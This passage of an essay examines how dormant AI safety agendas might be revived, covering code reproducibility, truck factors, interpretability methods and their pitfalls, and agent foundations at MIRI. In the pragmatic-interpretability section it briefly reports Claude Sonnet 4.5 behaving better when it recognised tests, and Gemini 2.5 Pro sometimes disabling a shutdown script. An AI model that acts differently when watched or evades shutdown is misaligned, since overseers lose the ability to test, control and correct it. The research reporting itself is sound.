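It is much easier to count how many of an agenda's results come with code that runs or a computer-checked proof. This count describes the record itself, so it gives some indication of the record's value.

For machine learning in general, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined papers accepted at five large conferences between 2021 and 2025, using a language model to find the code links and inspect the repositories. At NeurIPS, one of the five, the share of papers with training or test code rose from 38% in 2021 to 51% in 2024, then fell to 49% (2,608 of 5,287 papers) in 2025. Only 17% of that year's papers came with model weights. The language model found a likely code link in 5,066 of the 2025 papers, but 2,067 of the links did not lead to a repository the researchers could download. Some of these had never pointed to the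 paper's own code.

Researchers may also have the code but be unable to run it. In computer systems research, assistants working for Collberg and Proebsting got the software to build within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the papers in their study, and for 48.3% with no time limit. They did not check whether the results were right. Including systems that their authors believed would build raises the figure to 54.0%, but this relies on the authors' opinion and does not measure what their help would have achieved. One author said that only a student who had since left knew how to operate the prototype. Another, asked to clarify a paper, replied "I unfortunately have few recollections of the work".

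Code that runs may still do something other than what the paper describes. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention processing tricks that authors use to raise a score but leave out of the released code, and results that come from choosing the best of several training attempts. A better archive can help with some of this. *ReproBridge* (2026) packages cleaned-up code with its environment settings, scripts for launching each experiment and a guide, and tests the value of each part by removing it. Even a perfect package of this kind would not include the researchers' reasons for thinking the experiment worth doing.

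Machine-checked proofs have a similar gap. The computer confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, so a newcomer need not trust the author's algebra, but it cannot confirm that the definitions describe the problem researchers cared about. An agent foundations archive could therefore score 100% on this measure and still lack most of what its authors knew. Nobody appears to have counted machine-checked proofs across alignment or machine learning papers, or separately counted alignment papers with runnable code.

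### The truck factor

Software engineers have their own measure of dependence on individuals. The truck factor, or bus factor, is the number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before a project was in serious trouble. A common way of computing it comes from Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. Their program reads the project's history and gives each developer a degree of authorship, *DOA*, for each file:

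*DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)*

*FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *DL* is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and *AC* is the number that others have made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and changed it ten times, and Ben changed it four times. Ana scores 5.51 and Ben 3.18, so Ana is the only author.

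The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files and repeats this until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. If Ana is the only author of six out of ten files, removing her leaves at most four with an author, so the truck factor is 1.

Low truck factors are normal. Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of 1 or 2 in 65% of 133 popular projects. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) applies a simpler measure, the smallest number of developers responsible for half of a project's changes, to 189.9 million projects. Merging each person's different names and addresses raised the share of projects that depend on one developer from 90% to 96%.

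The estimate depends heavily on which files the program counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the program counted its thousands of contributed installation recipes and 2 when it left them out. In the researchers' survey of developers, 84% of valid answers at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but only 53% with the truck factor.

Open source projects often survive losing their core developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their core developers, and that 128 of these (41%) attracted a replacement, usually one person. The new maintainers stepped in mainly because they used the software themselves. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them less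 popular, and found that 89% had lost their core team at least once and only 27% of those found a new core developer. Having users seems to help. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) found that among 18,247 scientific software projects, infrastructure, which more other software depends on, lasted longest.

Alignment has at least one similar case, TransformerLens, a library for interpretability experiments, though nobody seems to have computed its truck factor. Over 500 public code repositories relied on it, according to a supporter's comment on Manifund's crowdfunding page *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*. Its creator had not been involved for some time, and its upkeep depended heavily on the lead developer, Bryce Meyer, and a small grant. The page asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded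 to the end of the year.

The truck factor is based on the assumption that people understand the code they write, and language models have made that assumption less reliable. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated the effect on 24 well-known projects by crediting part of the developers' work to ChatGPT, and most of their scenarios changed the expertise measures. If a model wrote a file and nobody read it closely, there may be nobody who understands it, even though it has an author on record.

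For an agenda, counting capabilities would be better than counting files. An evaluator could list what the group can do, note who can do each thing unaided, and work out how many people would have to leave before half the items had no one who could do them. This would work for theorists as well as programmers, but the group must report honestly who can do what.

### Reports of difficulty

Collins proposes a way to report an experiment's difficulty and illustrates it with made-up figures. His imagined team took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs to get its first result, and now needs about 7 runs of two hours each, which cuts the total running time from about 165 days to about 14 hours.

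The effort behind a first success is a rough guide to *C₀*, though pioneers also spend time on dead ends that a later group might avoid. The team's present effort is lower than *Cₚ*, because the team no longer has to learn anything. The drop from the first effort to the present one therefore gives an idea of *C₀ − Cₚ*, which is the sum of the value of the record and the absolute loss. To find out how much of the saving is in the notebooks and how much would be lost with the team, someone else has to repeat the work using only the notebooks.

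The figures would still help a person attempting a revival decide when to give up. Machine learning researchers do not seem to report such figures routinely, although they commonly use software that logs every training run. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit these logs with their papers so that reviewers can check the results. Their proposal covers the experiments behind a paper's claims, but authors would also have to include the failures to measure difficulty.

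### Questions for the four cases

None of these proxies works equally well for a theorem, a debate transcript and a training run. The case studies therefore put the same four questions to each agenda, in this order:

1. What do the artefacts contain? The answer bears on the value of the record.
2. What do they leave out? This includes failed attempts, reasons for choices and standards of judgment, as well as anything a company keeps secret.
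3. Who holds the rest? A skill that hundreds of people share across many employers is safer than one that three people share in one office.
4. How fast would a newcomer learn of a mistake?

The last question matters because quick, reliable feedback can partly replace a teacher. In the sapphire experiment, almost every mistake lowered the reading, so a higher reading usually meant better technique. Interpretability results can be harder to judge. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate a circuit that an AI research agent had reported. The replicated circuit overlapped with the original and scored higher (0.72 against 0.66), but the discrepancy cast doubt on the original method and its evaluation.

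The worst case is what Collins calls the experimenters' regress. When people disagree about what the right result is, they cannot use the result to tell whether an experiment was done properly, and they cannot settle the disagreement without knowing which experiments to trust. A newcomer reviving an agenda with this problem could work for years without finding out that something was wrong.

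## Mechanistic interpretability: what the software holds and what researchers judge

Interpretability researchers have turned many of their methods into free software, so a newcomer can download a model and a library and run a standard experiment with a few lines of code. But the software carries out only some of the steps between noticing what a model does and explaining how it does it, so the code would probably preserve only part of the agenda if it went dormant.

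### One investigation, step by step

Researchers have often studied a simple grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave some milk to", the model continues with "Mary".

Choosing this behaviour to study takes judgment. The behaviour is simple enough that a person could hope to explain it completely, but the model cannot succeed by just repeating the most recent name. Researchers have no tool to predict whether explaining a behaviour will teach them anything about other behaviours or models.

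The researcher then writes a second, "corrupted" prompt, which resembles the first but has a different answer. Choosing this prompt also takes judgment, and the choice limits what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that track the language, and may miss the ones that recall facts. For the grammar task, a suitable second prompt changes only the giver ("Mary gave some milk to"), which makes the answer "John".

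Software does the next step, activation patching. It runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. It then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. The component is often an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. If the answer shifts back towards "Mary", the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

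Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the output as a difference, here the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". They rescale the result:

*patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose the output is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch. The score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch undid three quarters of the effect of changing the prompt. The program repeats this for every head and plots the scores.

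To trace the circuit, programs can test the connections between components and discard those that make little difference, but someone has to choose the threshold. Zhang and Nanda tried a simple automatic rule that kept only heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the effect by the difference in raw scores, the rule found one of the three "name movers", heads that copy a name into the answer. They concluded that finding the whole circuit also took extensive manual inspection and a more precise form of patching.

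Researchers name the parts mostly by judgment, looking at what a head attends to in many prompts and putting the pattern into words. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another small model. An earlier paper had labelled the head as attending to the previous token (a word or piece of a word), but in 150 samples of ordinary text, it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time.

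Finally, the researcher decides whether the account is true. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a wide range of prompts, disrupting every component outside the proposed circuit, and checking that the model still behaves the same way. Software can run this test, but people decide how varied the prompts must be and how much performance loss to accept. A circuit that passes may still include unnecessary parts.

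### What a score of 0.75 does not settle

An equally reasonable experiment could have given the same head a very different score, so the score alone doesn't show how important the head is.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only if A and B both give it the right information. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so A scores zero even though the circuit depends on it. Corrupting A in a clean run would have revealed this dependence. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A reveals its role and corrupting A does not.

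A high score can also overstate the role of a component near the end of the model, since its clean activations already include the results of earlier computation. When researchers disable a name mover, backup heads partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, leaving only about 30% of the original effect visible.

The way a researcher corrupts the prompt also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping key words for similar ones with adding random noise to the model's representation of those words. In a test of factual recall, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words, and the clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 was not noticeable with swapped words.

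The score is also not strictly a proportion, because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. If the patched output above had been 4, the score would have been 1.25. Individual results may also vary widely even when the average is good. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that the same intervention often fails to produce the same change on similar inputs.

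Most of these warnings are now published, so they are no longer tacit. Heimersheim and Nanda based their guide on their own experience, and it is close to the codebook that economists would expect a maturing field to produce. But a newcomer looking at a puzzling plot still has to work out which warning applies.

### What the archive contains

Someone reviving the agenda would find plenty to work with. Much of the archive consists of sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into more readable features. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *x* as

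*x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction learned in training, and each *f* is the strength of one feature. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that a few features describe each activation. This training is expensive, so public copies save a newcomer money as well as time.

Researchers also make attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another as a model produced a particular output. Anthropic (2025) released a library that draws these graphs for models with public weights.

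| Artefact | What it gives a newcomer |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Code for recording and overwriting activations |
| nnsight | Similar access, including to models on remote servers |
| SAELens | Code for training and analysing sparse autoencoders |
| Gemma Scope | Trained sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models |
| Neuronpedia | A website for exploring features and attribution graphs |
| Anthropic's circuit-tracing library | Code for producing attribution graphs |

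Somebody has to keep this software working as new models appear. TransformerLens has depended heavily on one developer for its upkeep, and researchers were still using it in 2026. Haklay and colleagues built their experiments on it, as did Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* For all of these tools, a recent release that supports current models would be better evidence of maintenance than a citation in a new paper, because researchers can keep using a library long after anyone last fixed a bug in it.

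Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments behind some of the best-known results, however well the archive is maintained, because those experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are private. They can still run the published methods on other models.

### The trained eye

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They labelled features by reading texts that activated them, and grouped related features by hand under names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the results,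 so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

This was one of the successes. By their own rough estimate, the researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

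Lindsey and colleagues report that "to a trained eye" the main mechanisms can become visible in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours. Validation takes additional time. They found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive interface, which takes time to master. They give no comparable times for beginners, so readers cannot tell how much time a beginner would save with a practitioner's help.

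Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has tried to explain how people acquire research taste. He uses the term to cover judgments about which problem to choose, which anomaly to pursue, which experiment would distinguish two explanations, and which finding deserves a paper. He divides taste into quick intuition, explicit understanding of the field, a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to keep going after setbacks.

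Nanda compares acquiring research taste to training a network on very little data, and does not think taste is mystical or innate. An experiment can give a result within hours or days, but it may take months to learn whether the idea behind a project was any good. A researcher who finds this out once every six months will have done so ten times after five years, while one who gets an experimental result every working day will have more than a thousand results.

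A mentor can speed this up by giving a verdict before the project's results are in. Nanda suggests predicting what the mentor will say and then studying the surprises. He also warns that people usually become confident before their intuitions become accurate.

In Collins's terms, the explicit understanding is relational knowledge, and Nanda has written much of it down. The intuition is closer to somatic knowledge.

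### Convincing explanations that were wrong

Slow learning matters more because mistakes are not obvious. Standard interpretability tools can produce attractive results even when there is nothing to find.

*LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes two such failures. A model's attention maps still looked linguistically structured after changes to the inputs that should have disrupted that structure. A method for inferring word properties from a model's internal features scored highly even when the features were random or corrupted.

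*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning demonstration in which standard statistics detected apparent activity in a dead salmon. It collects similar failures in AI, including methods that found explanations for random networks and circuits that changed with minor experimental choices. Another example is a form of patching that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examined on the same grammar task. Researchers replace only part of a component's activation, and the model's answer changes as they hoped. But the patch may have worked by activating an alternative pathway, in which case they have not found where the model normally stores the information.

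Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A newcomer who checked only how much variation they accounted for would think the autoencoders were working well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers built on sparse autoencoders and found that simple alternatives could match them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results had "initially tricked" the researchers, and that the gains disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative.

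Other researchers caught many of these errors, which is also evidence of a working community. The controls are now published, so a newcomer can run the same analysis on a random network without having to think of the idea. But a new method may need a control that nobody has thought of yet, and experienced colleagues are more likely to ask for it.

### The pragmatic turn

Experts can also take a long time to discover that a method is disappointing. Google DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of the year it mainly tried to make them reconstruct activations better. Nanda said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much from the reconstruction work.

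To see whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then used them to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by tricks absent from the training data. They compared this approach with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

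The autoencoders helped the team notice formatting differences that distinguished harmful from harmless examples but had nothing to do with harm. Removing these differences may have helped the probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised a more basic objection. He doubted that the experiment tested whether the autoencoders had found the right features, because even a perfect division into features might not make a better classifier. Google DeepMind replied that the change of priorities was also based on several other failed applications and known defects. Both sides accepted the measurements but disagreed about what they implied for the method, and a newcomer could not settle that disagreement by rerunning the code.

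In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced a wider change. It would shift its focus from completely reverse-engineering networks to problems that matter for safety, and check its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a later goal. The team had been disappointed by progress towards full reverse engineering, and more capable models now displayed worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly.

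Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in some alignment tests, but it had also become better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this from its activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders gave no better result, despite years of work on them.

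According to the team, several skills remained useful after the change:

- manipulating a model's activations
- investigating in depth why a model did something
- designing experiments that could prove a favoured explanation wrong
- using tools to suggest explanations nobody had thought of.

Nanda adds experience with the many pitfalls and confounders of such work. One of the team's investigations needed the judgment but none of the specialised tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a task. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied.

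This is a team's account of its own strengths, and researchers have an interest in believing that their skills transfer, but the account still helps show which skills last. Within about two years, the team had much less use for skill at improving reconstruction scores, but it still benefited from the habit of doubting good-looking results.

Not all other researchers have followed. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic prefers to explore first and usually adds a measurable task only at the end. The Google DeepMind post attributes the team's success partly to great research taste and partly to early access to new models. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that the most important breakthroughs rarely begin with a theory of change. Work on circuits and features continues elsewhere, and in 2026 some researchers returned to studying single neurons.

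The field has a hundred or more people spread over several companies and universities, so it would keep its general skills if any one of them left. Skills specific to full reverse engineering are easier to lose, because someone can work in interpretability for years without practising them.

### Agents that run the analysis

AI agents might supply some of the missing judgment. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses them to find and label features, and its code is public. Two other 2026 studies measured how well agents explain the parts of a circuit that somebody has already located.

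Khan and colleagues tested agents on 84 small models with 163 components whose functions were known by construction. For each component, the agent inspected the activations, proposed a function and designed an intervention to test it. The agent that did best at sorting components into five broad roles was right for 79% of them, while always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Another agent correctly described what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases. Describing the components in detail was harder, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

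The stronger agents usually proposed sensible explanations. They failed more often when testing those explanations, because they made incomplete plans, wrote code that did not run or left hypotheses unresolved. In a more realistic test, one agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components of an arithmetic circuit in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations of six published circuits with those of human experts. The agent was competitive with the experts but did not consistently match them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well, so letting the agent design experiments brought no consistent benefit. The comparison was imperfect because the underlying model seemed to have memorised at least one of the published answers, and because the agent's explanation was sometimes more accurate than the human one.

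Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so current agents can probably do better. But more capable agents may not make the agenda's own tools more valuable. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) notes that agents can also investigate a model through its behaviour alone. It reports that current interpretability tools, such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), have given agents no clear gains.

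### Do the tools preserve the agenda?

Interpretability is arguably the most codified of the four agendas. Its basic operations are programs, many of the models it studies are public, and its practitioners have published unusually frank advice. An AI agent can already do much of a routine circuit analysis. If the goal of a revival were to repeat a known experiment on an old model, help from practitioners would save a competent newcomer little time, and better agents would reduce that saving further.

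Sceptics can reply that tools spread faster than the judgment to use them. *PatchLens* (2026), for example, adapts activation patching for non-experts. Such improvements make convincing plots easier to produce but no more likely to be right.

The sceptics have the stronger case if the goal is to find a circuit in a new model and persuade other researchers that it is real. The agents were weakest at designing a test that could fail and recognising when a result was too good to be true, and experienced people made mistakes at the same steps. Someone working only from the archive would probably get results quickly but take much longer to learn which to trust.

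Researchers could preserve part of that judgment as exercises that give feedback. A newcomer can practise on models with known circuits, like those Khan and colleagues used, and find out immediately when an explanation is wrong, although these models are small and partly artificial. A group about to shelve the agenda could also save real explanations that looked convincing but later failed, with their original plots, and keep the control that exposed each error in a separate file.

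## Agent foundations: how a small community passes on its problem framings

Agent foundations has very little software, unlike interpretability, where a newcomer can download tools and get a result before understanding why anyone wanted it. Work in agent foundations consists mostly of definitions, proofs and essays, which a patient reader can check alone, without access to a company's models or computers. That reader may still not recover the problem framing, which is a way of posing a question that determines what would count as an answer and which simplifications are allowed.

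### A theorem and the question behind it

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a result called logical induction, which concerns the probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. For example, a person who has not worked out the billionth digit of π would still like to say that it has a one in ten chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory is little help here, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the reasoner already knows, however long the derivation.

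The researchers treated such probabilities as prices in a betting market. Every day, an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if a given statement is true. Another program slowly proves theorems, which settles the bets. The traders are all the betting strategies that a program can compute reasonably quickly. Let *W* be what a trader's cash and tickets could be worth, given the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days,

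*W never falls below some fixed −L, but has no upper limit*

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is an algorithm whose prices no trader can exploit.

Suppose the market kept charging 0.20 for tickets on distant digits of π being 7, even though sevens turn up a tenth of the time, in no pattern that a fast program could detect. A trader that sold these tickets would collect 0.20 for each and pay out 0.10 on average. It could make unlimited money at limited risk by keeping its outstanding bets small. Since no trader can do this, the price has to approach 0.10.

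A mathematician can check the proof without knowing what it was for. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper and was MIRI's executive director at the time, explained the proof's purpose two years later in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that a few years earlier he and his colleagues could not write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. This excited him more than any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper. MIRI calls such progress "deconfusion", which Soares explains as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

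Without this background, a reader would probably misjudge the simplifications. The algorithm is far too slow for real problems, and many of its guarantees concern only the long run. Soares wanted to know whether any coherent account was possible, so speed hardly mattered for his purpose, though an engineer might see these limits as defects. The background also affects what counts as progress, since by his standard a good definition with no theorem would presumably be worth more than a faster algorithm that left everyone just as puzzled.

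A proof also records only the route that worked. Someone reviving the agenda would want to know which other definitions the researchers tried and why they dropped them, to avoid spending months on the same ones. Soares apologises that all the MIRI papers he wrote for academic publication do "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about. He knew of no AI venue that would publish a report on how someone became less confused, and he adds that the answer usually sounds obvious once somebody has stated it. He repeatedly met people who had read some of the papers, tried to infer the motives behind them, and deeply misunderstood those motives.

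Much of this is relational tacit knowledge, since Soares could put it into words and eventually published some of it in a blog post. But the researchers were still working out what their theorem meant. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Abram Demski, a member of the Agent Foundations team, chose his essay "Radical Probabilism" as one of his highlights of the year. He granted that one could see it as merely an explanation of logical induction, but he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. Interviews with the whole team in 2016 would probably have missed that shift, because nobody had made it yet.

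### Altair and his critics

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) tried to explain to outsiders what kind of work this is. He began by admitting that his ideas "are not well-communicated" and asked readers to help him understand them better.

Altair wants to understand agents, which are a real phenomenon, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. He distinguishes his work from that of scientists, who look for theories that fit what they observe, and from that of mathematicians, who derive theorems from axioms and need not describe anything real. He does not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to formulate and prove theorems. He has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he worries about do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment,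 and he thinks current AI models do not display the phenomenon he is studying. In his view, the field has enough information about agents but does not understand it.

Altair's model is the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove a great deal about computers without building any. He adds that Alan Turing developed the theory so that people could build better computers. A commenter disputed this, pointing out that Turing's 1936 work addressed a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version.

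The longest criticism came from a commenter who does not work on AI safety. The commenter had found nearly every attempt to explain agent foundations unsatisfying, and suggested that the explanations fail because the agenda doesn't make sense. The commenter argued that theorists need experiments to find out whether an elegant framework describes anything, and that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, though people remember the exceptions. Computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas that turned out to have a neat formal definition, so the commenter considered it weak evidence that agency has one too. Humans and existing AI models also behave like agents in some respects, and the commenter saw no reason to trust a theory of future AI that explained nothing about either.

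Another commenter compared the agenda with string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because its distinctive effects appear at scales no experiment can reach. The commenter argued that agent foundations researchers reason about idealised superintelligent systems and have persistently failed to connect them with real ones.

One defender answered with a list of ideas that began as philosophical or mathematical thinking, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. The first critic replied that scientists came to rely on such ideas only after checking them against observations and discarding the ones that failed.

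In his own, more limited reply, Altair said that by "experiments" he had meant things like running code on neural networks, not all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried whether his assumptions matched the world, and he hoped to produce a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more.

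This answers the charge that he does not care whether his theory is true, but it gives the critics nothing to test in the meantime. One commenter offered a small example of a test. They had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences from a theoretical distribution that favours simple patterns, and reported that this seemed to be true. They described the link to theory as very loose.

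### Why outsiders cannot easily judge

Skill is especially hard to tell from confidence in agent foundations, because theorists don't build anything like a laser, which soon either works or fails. Checking the proofs does not help much, because a correct theorem may still be irrelevant to AI. Successes are not a reliable test either, because if Soares is right that a good answer sounds obvious once stated, outsiders will be unimpressed by the agenda's successes as well as its failures. He wrote that many people at MIRI had their own models of which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but that for the moment the case rested mostly on abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations. An outsider would have to accept much of MIRI's view of the problem before using those models, a difficulty that resembles the experimenters' regress but involves definitions instead of measurements.

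John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies how agents form concepts, argues that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano reached essentially the same subproblem by very different paths. This subproblem, called ontology identification, is roughly how to find the things people care about within an AI's own way of representing the world. The three knew of one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence of insight than it would be from researchers who had worked separately.

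A funder could arrange a cleaner test by giving several practitioners the same set of proposed definitions, some with known flaws, and asking each separately which ones miss the point. If they agreed, they would have a shared standard that a newcomer could try to learn, though the standard itself could be mistaken.

### Passing on the framing

For years MIRI largely dealt with the problem by choosing people who already thought in the right way. Soares recalled that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste, and that it only knew how to speed up its work by adding a rather unusual kind of mathematician. Choosing people this way keeps a small group productive but makes it hard to replace.

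In 2018 MIRI also recommended written training material, including Garrabrant's fixed point exercises and its own research guide, to people who wanted to develop intuitions for the agenda's problems. A fixed point is a value that a function leaves unchanged, and the proof of logical induction uses fixed points to find prices at which traders cannot profit. A student can learn the technique from such exercises, but recognising that a question about belief should be modelled as a market and solved with a fixed point is a different skill.

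Wentworth tried to teach that kind of skill directly. In his 2021 post *The Apprentice Experiment*, he described taking on one apprentice to test his ideas about training researchers. In the summer of 2022 he tried his methods on a group in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth (2022) describes how he put participants into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a facilitator who also wrote up the work. He based the facilitator's role on a claim he attributes to Soares, that turning a vague intuition into rigorous mathematics involves at most two people, and the second only helps the first express the idea. The facilitator asks for examples, summarises what they have understood and restates the argument. They do not suggest solutions or point out flaws, because it is easy to accidentally replace a half-formed intuition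 with somebody else's idea.

Participants practised this in a conjecture exercise. One person began with a concrete story, and the other kept interrupting to ask for physical examples. Wentworth's own illustration is a party:

1. The host wants ten people, who could be doing almost anything that night, to end up in one room.
2. To achieve this, the host has to send everyone the same time and place.
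3. More generally, a system that steers the world into a small set of possible states must take actions that "point in the same direction".
4. The pair then tries to express this claim in mathematics, starting with what kind of object each thing in it is.
5. Finally they "wiggle" the example, changing whatever the mathematics leaves free, to see whether the same things were free in the story.

The last step tests whether the theorem captures the intuition. The theorem fails if its formal statement allows changes that would ruin the party or forbids changes that would not matter.

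In the framing exercise, participants took a concept such as stable equilibrium and looked for three examples unlike any they had thought of before. They then asked what was interesting about each example in light of the concept. Wentworth believes people usually fail to apply mathematical ideas because they do not notice new situations where the ideas fit. He also found that strange examples force people to decide which parts of a concept are essential.

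These instructions are detailed enough for strangers to follow, so Wentworth had codified part of his teaching. He had more trouble with an exercise on designing quick experiments, in which participants were supposed to look for ways of observing a system that could reveal things they had not thought to ask about, rather than tests that answered one question. Wentworth reports that the exercise "relied pretty heavily on me personally giving groups feedback" on how well their ideas did this, and he thought it needed more work to make it legible to others. A commenter later linked to an exercise for training a "shoulder John", an imagined Wentworth whose reactions a student could consult in his absence.

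The training period lasted three weeks, but Wentworth estimated that he would need more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. The extra time would go to technical subjects and practice with very hard problems. He had himself spent at least a month on each of several famous problems, including the Collatz conjecture, trying to solve them outright. He did not know how often people should repeat the workshops or whether the skills would last, though participants reported getting a lot from doing each workshop once.

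His figure of one year is a single teacher's guess about how long it would take to train someone like himself, but it is one of the few available estimates of *Cₚ*, the effort needed to gain a capability when both artefacts and practitioners are available. The conjecture exercise also needs a person who has the intuition. A group about to close could use it, but ten years later a facilitator would have nobody to question.

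### MIRI's private research

In 2017 MIRI began new research directions alongside its public work on agent foundations. Soares wrote in general terms that the researchers were looking for an alternative to the way developers train neural networks that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. They were also looking for parts of thinking that people could inspect, and testing some specific alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like formal logic. Shlegeris, another staff member, said little more in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* than that his share of the undisclosed work involved mathematics and programming.

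By the end of 2018, MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless somebody made a case for releasing them. Soares argued that a better theory of how to aim an AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could predict which insights would do so. He said that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole areas of thought because of this risk, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that they gained much from half-confused ideas.

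He expected the policy to speed up the research overall, but also to make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers, raise money, and get useful criticism from visitors and researchers elsewhere.

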